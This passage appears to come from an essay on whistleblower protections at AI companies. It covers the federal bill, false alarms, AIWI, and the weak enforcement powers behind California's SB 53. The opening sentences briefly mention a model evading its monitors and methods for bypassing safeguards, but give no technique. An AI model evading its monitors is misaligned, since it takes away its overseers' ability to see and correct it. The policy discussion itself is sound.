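Companies have good reasons to limit what staff reveal. A description of how a model evades its monitors could help a rival, and a working method for bypassing its safeguards could help criminals. A leak can do harm even when the person responsible is sincere. Theodore Hall, who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, later said he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons.

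Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees pass secrets to competitors. They approve of the federal bill partly because it protects reports to officials and managers but not to the media. This compromise seems reasonable for technical details but is harder to justify for opinions, since Hubinger could tell the public that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence without revealing how any of its models worked.

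Alarms can also be mistaken, as the former OpenAI engineer's was in 2023. All four sets of rules protect people who are wrong but had reasonable grounds, because otherwise only those who were certain would speak. If nineteen reports in twenty are mistaken and each takes investigators two weeks to check, finding the one real danger takes forty weeks of work. That work is worthwhile if the danger is serious, but the delay could matter if the reports arrive together. AIWI can help reduce false alarms by letting staff anonymously put a question to outside experts, without revealing confidential information, before deciding whether to report.

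A confidential report to an official is less likely to leak than a public post, but it is only useful if the official can act on it. LawAI warns that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the state office that receives companies' incident reports has no clear power to make the companies change anything. An engineer who meets every condition in SB 53 could therefore keep their job but have reported the danger to someone with no power to do anything about the model.
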